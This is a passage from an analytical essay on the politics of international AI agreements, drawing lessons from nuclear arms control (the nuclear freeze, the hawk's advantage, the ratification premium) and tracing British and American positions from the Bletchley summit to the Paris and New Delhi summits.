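| 17 April 1982 | Reagan declares that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| 12 June 1982 | Nearly a million people demonstrate in New York |
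| Autumn 1982 | The freeze wins referendums in nine of ten states |
| Spring 1983 | The House of Representatives passes a freeze resolution; the Republican Senate defeats a similar one |
| Autumn 1983 | Reagan suggests to his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons |
| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election against a Democratic Party that has endorsed the freeze |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
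| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

David Gergen, then the White House communications director, recalled that officials saw the freeze movement as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies whose members travelled the country speaking against the freeze. He told Wittner he had feared that Congress would stop funding new nuclear weapons and that the issue would hurt Reagan in the 1984 election.

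Reagan attacked the nuclear freeze movement while adopting some of its language. In his April 1982 radio address, he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. That November, he said foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign, a claim the FBI's report did not support. He may therefore have made the April statement to calm the public while the weapons programme went ahead.

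According to Knopf, the Reagan administration had intended to delay new arms talks until it had completed a huge programme of nuclear modernisation. Pressure from the freeze movement led it to begin negotiating with the Soviet Union earlier than planned and to hurry to work out its own proposals, though it never accepted a freeze. On this account, the movement changed when Reagan negotiated, and perhaps how seriously his officials prepared, but did not determine what he asked for.

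### Was it the protesters or Gorbachev?

The rival explanation is that Moscow deserves most of the credit. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that Gorbachev contributed at least as much as Reagan to ending the Cold War. Gorbachev was strongly averse to war and thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a mistake. Since he faced no elections, he could act on these views without first persuading the public. He replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, chose advisers who wanted cooperation, and was flexible on issues that had long obstructed agreement, such as inspections of Soviet nuclear sites. The Soviet Union was also falling behind the United States, which gave any Soviet leader a reason to seek relief from the arms race.

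The dates in the table suggest that both explanations are partly right. Protest explains better why Reagan started negotiating, and Gorbachev explains better why he got an agreement. Gorbachev came to power almost three years after Reagan's radio address, so he cannot have caused Reagan's earlier shifts. In autumn 1983, Reagan also told Secretary of State George Shultz that he might make his proposal if arms control "remains an issue", which points to politics at home. But the talks of Reagan's first term produced no treaty. The INF Treaty came nearly three years after Gorbachev took office, when the freeze movement had dwindled and the media had largely lost interest.

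Wittner, who is sympathetic to the movement, goes further, saying it achieved its objectives. He notes that Gorbachev met leaders of Western peace groups and publicly credited antiwar organisations with influencing his "new thinking" on foreign policy. If they did influence him, American protesters affected Soviet policy as well as their own government's. But Gorbachev was also trying to win over Western publics, so his statement is weak evidence of what changed his mind.

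Foreign initiatives and domestic pressure can also reinforce each other, because an offer from abroad is harder to reject when the public at home has been demanding negotiations. When Gorbachev wrote to propose nuclear reductions, Reagan noted in his diary, "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." Goldfien cites this as a sign of how Gorbachev's offers drew Reagan in. The entry also shows that Reagan was thinking about how a refusal would look.

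The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that public opinion on an issue can influence a government even if the issue does not decide how people vote. Reagan won in 1984 even though his opponents had adopted the popular position. But in 1982 his advisers did not know he would win, and they were already responding to what voters and members of Congress might do. Polls on AI regulation now find majorities about as large as those that supported the freeze. However, the freeze campaign had also held referendums covering about a third of the American electorate, which showed officials that its supporters would turn out to vote.

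### Why hawks can sell agreements more easily

Reagan's long record of opposing the Soviet Union helped him make peace with it. Political scientists call this the hawk's advantage, where a hawk is a leader who favours confrontation with foreign rivals. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who visited China in 1972.

The explanation is that leaders know more than voters about foreign governments. When a dove recommends an agreement, voters cannot tell whether it is safe or whether the dove would have recommended it anyway. A hawk dislikes compromise, so a hawk's support suggests that the agreement is good. Negotiating may also win hawks votes by making them look more moderate, but it confirms the suspicion that doves are soft.

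*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found in a series of survey experiments that hawks have a domestic political advantage over doves when they begin a reconciliation with an enemy. Real polls show a similar pattern. Approval of President Carter's Soviet policy declined as he sought cooperation, whereas approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he engaged more actively with Moscow.

Hawks can have an advantage with voters at home, but Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may have more difficulty getting a favourable response from the adversary, which reconciliation also needs. Goldfien replies that foreign leaders often prefer to deal with an elected hawk, because a hawk can deliver on an agreement. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred "rightists". In July 1986 Nixon advised Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan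 instead of waiting for a more dovish president, and Gorbachev needed little convincing.

Goldfien also argues that doves have the advantage in autocracies. A ruler who does not need voters' trust gains nothing from a tough reputation, and a dove is more willing to make concessions. The most promising combination is therefore a hawk in the democracy and a dove in the autocracy. Besides Reagan and Gorbachev, he examines Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who made peace in the late 1970s even though their countries shared a border and had fought over territory. Both cases paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove and ended well, so they provide no evidence of how often other combinations fail. President Trump's AI talks with Xi Jinping in 2026 may be another example of the hawk's advantage, but under Goldfien's theory the outcome also depends heavily on how much Xi wants cooperation.

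### What the Senate charges for a treaty

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that doves, like hawks, can get arms control treaties approved, but have to make larger concessions to do so. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium. Their evidence is a mathematical model and two pairs of historical cases.

In the model, each country spends some share of its resources on its military. A politician values the resources left over for other purposes, plus the country's share of the two sides' combined military effort, weighted by how hawkish the politician is. If *m* is the country's own military spending, *f* is the adversary's and *g* is the weight, the politician's satisfaction is:

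(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 25 percent of their resources on their militaries and that a treaty would cut both to 15 percent. The hawk's weight is 1 and the dove's is 0.64.

| Outcome | Hawk's satisfaction | Dove's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.250 | 1.070 |
| Both countries cut | 1.350 | 1.170 |
| The adversary cheats and only the home country cuts | 1.225 | 1.090 |

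A hawkish leader would sign an arms control agreement only if the adversary seemed likely to comply. A dovish leader, who already considers military spending too high, would prefer to sign either way. A senator who cannot judge the adversary's intentions can therefore learn about them only from a hawk's signature.

A dovish president can solve the problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows as much about the adversary as the White House does. That senator will usually want something in return, most often higher spending on weapons the treaty doesn't limit. The endorsement is still evidence that the treaty is safe, even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a hawkish senator would demand much larger concessions to support an unsafe treaty.

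Kreps and colleagues compare four presidents who signed broadly similar agreements with Moscow to limit strategic nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | President | What the president offered | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New submarines and bombers, which his administration already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | A defence budget increase of about 4 percent | Withdrawn without a vote |
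| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Almost nothing | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Carter came closer to getting SALT II ratified than the result suggests. He needed two thirds of the Senate and could not rely on the hawks in his own party. Henry Jackson, a leading hawk, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who was considering a run for president, also opposed it. The White House then turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn offered his support in return for a larger defence budget, and in August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for annual growth of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent. He resisted for months, partly because he risked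 losing senators on the left if he raised spending, but in December he announced an increase of around 4 percent.

By then Soviet actions were making the treaty harder to defend. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had already delayed the Senate's hearings, and at the end of December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter gave up on a vote. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid to late August. If he is right, domestic bargaining delayed the vote long enough for events abroad to end the treaty's chances of approval.

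The same difficulty affects the comparison between presidents. The apparent penalty for doves may partly reflect bad timing. Nixon presented SALT I while relations with Moscow were improving, and conditions were similarly favourable when Bush presented SORT. Carter faced growing alarm about Soviet behaviour, and Obama asked for votes on New START two years after Russia had invaded Georgia. New START also contained a new inspection system for senators to examine, whereas SORT relied on an existing one.

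Party loyalty could produce the same pattern as well. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans underground tests too, came to a vote in October 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. It failed by 48 votes to 51. Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported it, but only 7 percent of Republicans did. In 1963, 76 percent of Republicans had supported Kennedy's more limited test ban. Opponents in 1999 argued that other countries could hide small explosions and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. A senator who believed this and a senator who simply wanted to deny Clinton a success would have voted the same way, and Kreps and colleagues find that their model cannot distinguish the two. (The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume after the vote.)

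Growing polarisation increases the concessions that Democratic presidents in particular must make to get treaties ratified, which gives them a reason to avoid treaties, as Obama did with Iran. Public support does little to reduce those concessions. Just before the vote on New START, a majority of Americans favoured the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it, so senators could bargain over it without worrying much about voters' reactions.

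### How far the comparison with AI holds

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements because each of these technologies has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Their comparison is about how to design an agreement, not whether AI could produce the same public pressure as nuclear weapons.

Fallout gave people a physical harm to object to, and loss of control over AI has no obvious equivalent. The freeze movement, however, grew out of fear of a war that had not happened. Its supporters knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a nuclear explosion could do, and groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility gave talks on what a nuclear war would mean. Campaigners on AI, by contrast, have to persuade people that an unprecedented catastrophe is possible. A serious accident might persuade them, though the test ban suggests that governments could respond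 by fixing only the harm people had noticed.

The freeze campaign also had a demand that fit into one sentence and applied equally to both superpowers, which weakened the objection that restraint would help the Soviet Union. Many AI polls ask Americans to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. A proposal for both countries to stop at the same time would avoid that choice, at least on paper. But the public's concerns about AI are much more varied, and governments can deal with most of them at home. A movement that united these concerns might be large without putting any pressure on its government to negotiate with other countries.

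Nuclear and AI agreements also differ in who would bear the burden. Governments own nuclear weapons, and a president who wants to stop testing them can order it. Private companies build most frontier AI systems, so a president who promised limits abroad would probably need new laws or the companies' cooperation at home. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not extend to agreements that create clear economic winners and losers. Few interest groups take part in debates over arms control. Where many do, a president has more people to satisfy, and legislators can get information from sources other than the White House and a few expert colleagues. An AI treaty would probably face opposition from such groups.

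Carter and Obama won support for limiting some weapons by spending more on others. A president who needed hawks' votes for an AI treaty might likewise offer more money for military AI, which could bring back some of the risks the treaty was meant to reduce.

The nuclear precedent is least encouraging on verification. START I, a US–Soviet treaty signed in 1991, allowed each side to keep inspectors at certain weapons sites around the clock. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Both sides also used satellites to check compliance. But an AI model is a file that people can copy, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. Biological weapons are a closer parallel in this respect. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme in violation of the 1972 ban, which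 had no inspection system, and other countries learned the truth from defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification.

Governments can start talking before they agree on inspections. Protest had its clearest effect on Eisenhower and Reagan before anyone had settled what inspectors would be allowed to see. None of the AI summit declarations since 2023 has required inspections, so a government under similar public pressure could agree to attend a summit long before it was ready to accept a treaty.

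## Britain: from hosting the first summit to refusing to sign in Paris

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, convened the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Keir Starmer's Labour government refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025. Voters seem to have had little to do with either decision. Sunak was worried about the technology, and a summit also suited him politically. Labour had promised stricter AI rules than the Conservatives, so relations with Washington and the search for economic growth probably explain its refusal better than its programme does.

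### Why Sunak called the summit

Sunak gave his own account of the summit's origins in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 Tools and Weapons interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited him together in Downing Street. They told him that their systems were improving faster than they had expected, and that he would have to deal with the risks while he was in office. Sunak thought it over that night and told his staff the next day that world leaders needed a meeting devoted to AI. Some officials doubted that Britain could arrange one in six months.

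TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the May 2023 meeting differently. The conversation began politely with what AI could do for the British economy, but Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME also reports that he invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, so the idea may have been older than the visit.

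Both versions are imperfect evidence, because Sunak was speaking three years later as an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and TIME relied on two unnamed people. But in both, the prime minister took the risks seriously, and reports from the time agree. According to LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*, he told the executives that regulation needed international coordination. The government had also set up its task force for testing AI models a month before they arrived, so its concern predated their visit.

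A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for it, told MPs that he had wanted governments to meet before the models of 2024 came out. His evidence, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), focused on companies' spending. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 for about $60 million, and Clifford expected the 2024 models to cost 10 to 100 times as much. Larger investments had so far produced more capable systems, but nobody could predict what the next ones would be able to do.

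Clifford's evidence supports the view that new AI capabilities led to the talks. But part of the explanation must be specific to Britain, because every government could see what ChatGPT did, and Britain was the one that offered to host a summit.

ITPro Today reported that people in Britain saw the push for AI regulation as image-building for a "deeply unpopular" prime minister with an election approaching. If Sunak wanted votes, this was a poor way to win them. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data support his view, showing that interest in AI regulation stayed near zero throughout.

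A leader who expects to lose may care more about how people will remember him. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* cited The Guardian's view that a series of summits could be one of Sunak's most lasting legacies, even if he lost office the following year as widely expected. Gill suspected that Sunak was thinking partly about his legacy. Some people at a fringe event told PoliticsHome that he wanted a job in technology. He now advises two technology companies, which fits their guess but doesn't show what he was thinking in 2023.

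Brexit gave Britain another reason to look for a role because, as Gill notes, a country that had just left the EU would want to show that it could offer a more flexible alternative to the EU's rules. The government also wanted AI companies to come to Britain. The New Statesman described a strategy of light regulation and public investment, meant to attract the European headquarters of large AI firms. Clifford wrote before the summit that Britain's leadership on safety was already bringing in talent and investment. Sunak planned no AI law, and told Smith that the companies had trusted the new safety institute with their models because it was a technical body without a regulator's powers.

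Concern about safety and the wish to attract companies thus led to much the same policy, which makes the two motives hard to separate. The best evidence that the concern was genuine is a request that a government interested only in investment would have been unlikely to make. According to TIME, British negotiators asked companies in mid-2023 for their model weights, the files that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies would not consider it, and relations became strained. Officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run their tests through a chat interface.

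Hosting the summit brought Britain attention but only limited authority. President Biden told Sunak that Britain was a good place to hold it and sent his vice president. But in the same week the United States announced its own safety institute, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that Washington did not want to cede much leadership. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the summit more credit, arguing in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that it had moved the world forward on AI safety and that people were by then cynical about anything British ministers announced.

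### The dispute over China

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed in September 2023 that Britain had invited China to the summit. Only a week earlier, HuffPost UK reported, it had emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat. Downing Street replied that Britain "must be in the room" with China, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

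A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation, City AM reported in *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She argued that Beijing regarded AI as a means of state control and would not keep to anything agreed at Bletchley. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

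Other Conservatives disagreed. The Independent reported that senior MPs in the party had urged Sunak to invite China. Bob Seely told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was broadly good news, because it made no sense to shut China out before the conversation had started. His support was especially useful to Sunak because he had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing.

Sunak replied to his critics that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He later told Smith that leaving China out would have been the easiest option, and that he had discussed the invitation with Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. The Americans could have caused him much more trouble over the invitation than his own backbenchers could.

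The government also limited which meetings China could attend. Forrest and Devlin expected Chinese officials to attend only the first day, but Clifford told MPs that two sets of meetings had run in parallel on the second day.

| Session | Participants | Was China included? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | All 28 countries, with companies and researchers | Yes | Discussion of risks and how to reduce them |
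| Second day, chaired by the technology secretary | Ministers from all 28 countries | Yes | Plan for an international scientific report on AI |
| Second day, chaired by Sunak | Like-minded governments and nine AI companies | No | Non-binding agreement to test new models before release |

According to Clifford, the organisers had always meant to hold Sunak's session without China. Testing required security cooperation that Britain and China did not have, and Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West. The arrangement also weakened the objections from Conservative MPs, since the most sensitive talks took place without Chinese officials. Sunak's opponents had no vote to withhold, and Gill thought that he had survived the controversy.

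### Labour before and after the election

Labour supported the summit's purpose but complained about how Sunak ran it. Alex Davies-Jones, then a shadow technology minister, said in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* that the government had told her party nothing, and she feared that large technology companies would have too much influence at the summit. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, was not invited. But Davies-Jones thought the dangers of AI should not be a party political matter, so other governments had little reason to fear that a British election would undo what was agreed at Bletchley.

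In the 2024 election Labour went further than Sunak had, promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It won in July and kept some of the officials who had organised the summit. But Kraus points out that in the first half of 2025 the government was still delaying its AI legislation, though it had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. In July 2025 a minister, Twycross (2025), told a member of the House of Lords that the government still intended to legislate. She added that any law would have to fit a broader global approach to AI security and keep the burden on business low.

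Labour had practical reasons to hesitate. As TIME observed in January 2025, Britain's economy was struggling, and ministers hoped for growth from an industry that the large AI companies could expand or withdraw. The safety institute also depended on the same companies to volunteer their models for testing. A law could have made this access compulsory, but Britain has little jurisdiction over most of these companies.

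### The refusal in Paris

Kyle, by then technology secretary, said on Monday 10 February 2025 that Britain was still negotiating over the Paris statement. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that he also called the United States an "unignorable force". Britain and the United States both declined to sign the next day. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that 58 countries signed, including China, along with the EU and the African Union.

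Downing Street said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). A spokesman insisted, "This isn't about the US." Twycross repeated both reasons in her letter five months later. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Critics at home included the fact-checking charity Full Fact, which responded with *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

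Shortly after the summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus acknowledges that this may have been largely a rebranding, but the institute also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 Clifford had told MPs that bias was a safety risk. He described a demonstration at Bletchley in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the person asking was working class.

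### Growth, Washington or the wording?

The official objection to the wording is partly convincing. The Paris statement, as Computer Weekly quotes it, placed safety in a long list with sustainable development, gender equality and linguistic diversity. A government worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons could reasonably think that this said too little about safety. The complaint about vagueness is weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration was vague too. Clifford told MPs that Britain had needed to keep that declaration "relatively high-level". He considered China's signature worth having on those terms, and China signed the Paris statement as well.

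According to the Law Gazette, Britain and the United States refused for opposite reasons: Britain because the text was too weak, and the Trump administration because it disliked regulation. The agreements Britain did sign support this reading. American officials had reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive", yet Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit. But governments often sign texts they consider too weak, and signing this one would have done Britain no harm. Its reservations about the text therefore do not fully explain why it offended the French hosts by refusing to sign.

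Relations with Washington explain much of that gap. Starmer's government was dealing with a new American president who readily threatened tariffs and whose officials had just objected to the statement. Even if ministers made up their own minds about the text, the American refusal made it easier for them to refuse too, since Britain would not be alone. Downing Street's denial is weak evidence, because it would have said the same whether or not Washington had influenced the decision. Its spokesman also told reporters that he was unaware of the American reasons, a day after Kyle had answered questions about them.

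American pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The EU signed, although Trump had attacked its fines on American technology companies within days of taking office. Britain had to manage its trade relations with Washington without the EU's bargaining power, which may have made ministers more cautious. If so, leaving the EU gave Britain a reason both to host a summit in 2023 and to avoid annoying the United States in 2025. But Britain did not follow Washington on everything. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI, yet Britain held its first AI dialogue with China later that year. Britain also renamed its institute months before the United States renamed its own.

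The government's pursuit of economic growth explains the delay to the bill better than it explains the refusal to sign in Paris. Binding rules might have driven companies away, but the Paris statement imposed no duties on them. If the pursuit of growth influenced the refusal, it must have done so indirectly. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that Britain was sending a signal to markets and trade partners, and many of the investors Britain hoped to reach were American. There is no public evidence that any company asked ministers to refuse.

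British voters did not ask for it either. *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, by Public First, a consultancy that has done research with Microsoft and Google Cloud, reports that the public's main worries about AI were jobs and the manipulation of information. But the renamed institute moved away from its plans to study misinformation. Voters' wish for a stronger economy may have mattered indirectly, by making ministers more anxious to keep investors.

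Ministers most likely had real reservations about the text and refused to sign because agreeing with Washington mattered more to them than agreeing with Paris. If so, the change of government in the United States affected Britain's position more than Britain's own change of government did.

### Pressure from Parliament by late 2026

Much of Sunak's approach survived under Labour. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the government hired Henry de Zoete as an adviser on AI and investment in March 2026. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he led the work on the Bletchley summit as Sunak's AI adviser and now directs the AI Security Institute. Britain also kept attending the summits. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, stood in for Starmer in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Eastern Eye.

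Pressure in Parliament has mainly been for domestic rules. Campaigners have asked MPs and peers to support action on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. In September 2026, more than two years after Labour took office, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill.

Any effect of the committee's call on Britain's position abroad is hard to detect. The call came seven months after the New Delhi summit, so it cannot have influenced what Britain did there. Ministers can also ignore such a committee, or accept a bill without changing what they say at summits.

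A British law could still make Britain's promises in the talks more credible. Clifford admitted to MPs in 2023 that the companies could in theory withdraw from the Bletchley testing agreement the next day. If the law required them to submit their models for testing, British ministers could promise other governments testing that didn't depend on the companies' goodwill, at least for models sold in Britain.

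Sunak has moved towards firmer rules. In November 2025 he said that the right thing was not to regulate, because companies were cooperating with the institute's tests (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Six months later Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Sunak told Smith that governments could probably no longer rely on ad hoc arrangements and needed a framework for deciding which models to test and who should have access to them.

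## The United States, 2023 to 2025: a change of government reverses the American position

American officials helped negotiate the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden. Fifteen months later, three weeks into President Trump's second term, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. The change of government explains most of this reversal. The change took effect quickly because Biden had relied on an executive order and voluntary promises, which a successor can drop without Congress. The change of government explains less about the US–China talks on AI, which had stalled while Biden was in office.

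### Biden's policy and its support at home

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. It also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which made it easier for Republicans to attack it as a left-wing programme. Both houses of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, as Kraus notes, but passed no law on frontier AI.

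Without a law, the administration depended heavily on the companies' cooperation. The leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan said that the G7's code of conduct was "built heavily upon" those commitments. American companies had little reason to object to an international text that asked for roughly what they had already promised.

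Biden's government also introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 member states supported, including China. In late 2024 the government announced an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members included Australia, France and the EU. Because none of this required a vote in Congress, it didn't show whether Congress would have approved.

### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

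Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers the agreement in one sentence, with no date or agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called it a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement even vaguer. But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, did report the agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a line for AI emergencies.

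American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during the American election campaign. Washington had given its delegation a narrow mandate. American officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) said beforehand that they were not seeking a joint statement. They also ruled out joint research on frontier AI and any negotiation over American technology controls. Mid-level officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation.

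These limits protected Biden at home. Republicans could hardly accuse him of trading away chip export controls when his officials had publicly refused to discuss them, and a meeting with no planned result could not visibly fail. But there is no direct evidence that officials designed the meeting with the election in mind. They may have expected little from Beijing, and they would probably have defended the chip controls even in a non-election year.

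Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. Their Chinese counterparts dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Washington publicly complained about China's misuse of AI, while Beijing complained about American "restrictions and pressure".

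Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames mismatched delegations. He says the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. However, the White House (2024) statement on the meeting listed China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants, as well as its diplomats. China may therefore have sent people who could have discussed the technology but had other instructions.

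Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. According to the White House (2024) readout, they agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader commitment. Under the official wording, a military could use AI to interpret warning signals or suggest targets, as long as a person made the final decision.

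Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. A reporter asked why China had accepted the principle after rejecting a similar text at a conference on military AI in Seoul. Sullivan replied that the two countries had no such agreement at Woodside and now had one, according to the White House (2024) transcript.

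Biden no longer faced an election, and the understanding needed no vote in the Senate. The same facts made it fragile. WUTC (2024), a public radio station, reported that Biden was trying to secure his gains with Xi before Trump took over. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not."

A broader agreement would have met more resistance. In December the two countries extended a long-standing science and technology pact by five years. About a week later, Republican senators led by Jim Risch, the incoming chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, demanded that Biden revoke it, according to The New York Sun's *GOP Senators Demand Biden End Science and Technology Pact With Communist China*.

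Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China. He said they were "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem particularly interested. He has an interest in blaming his successors for the end of a channel he helped to create, but their conduct supports his account. The aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, which ended only when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

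### The reversal

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day in office. Within days he signed another, ordering officials to roll back policies that acted as "barriers to American AI innovation", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*.

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to the governments gathered in Paris. He said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four aims as making American AI the world standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias and ensuring that it benefits workers. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement.

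The government soon applied the same thinking to the American safety institute, which had helped other countries develop safety tests. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, Kraus reports, gave it the extra task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* contrasts his speech with the next day's General Assembly debate, which opened the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026, hours before the leaders' statement was due, according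 to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The Global Dialogue involves little of the control that Kratsios rejected. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as an annual meeting to discuss safe development, poorer countries' access to AI and whether national rules are compatible. The administration could still reasonably worry about where such discussions might lead. China wants the UN to lead AI governance, and Keaten and Chan point out that this could sideline the United States.

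The United States kept sending senior officials to these meetings but refused to endorse some of what the meetings produced. Axios (2025) warned that if AI caused a disaster, the country might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

### The administration's case

In his main argument, Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said that the new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation discouraged innovators from taking risks (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). He also accused foreign governments of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

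This argument has some merit. Kraus, who thinks democracies are wrong to neglect AI safety, accepts that early rules may suit later systems badly. For example, a law might require one round of testing before release, which could miss the most important changes if future systems keep learning once people are using them. Kraus also gives the opposing argument that basic safeguards could prevent a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry.

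Vance's argument is against laws, but the Paris statement was not a law. Biden had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration without getting a frontier AI law through Congress, and Trump could have signed in Paris and still opposed every regulation proposed at home. The argument is stronger against the EU, whose AI Act and digital laws do bind American companies. Refusing to sign let Vance show his opposition to those laws but did not change them.

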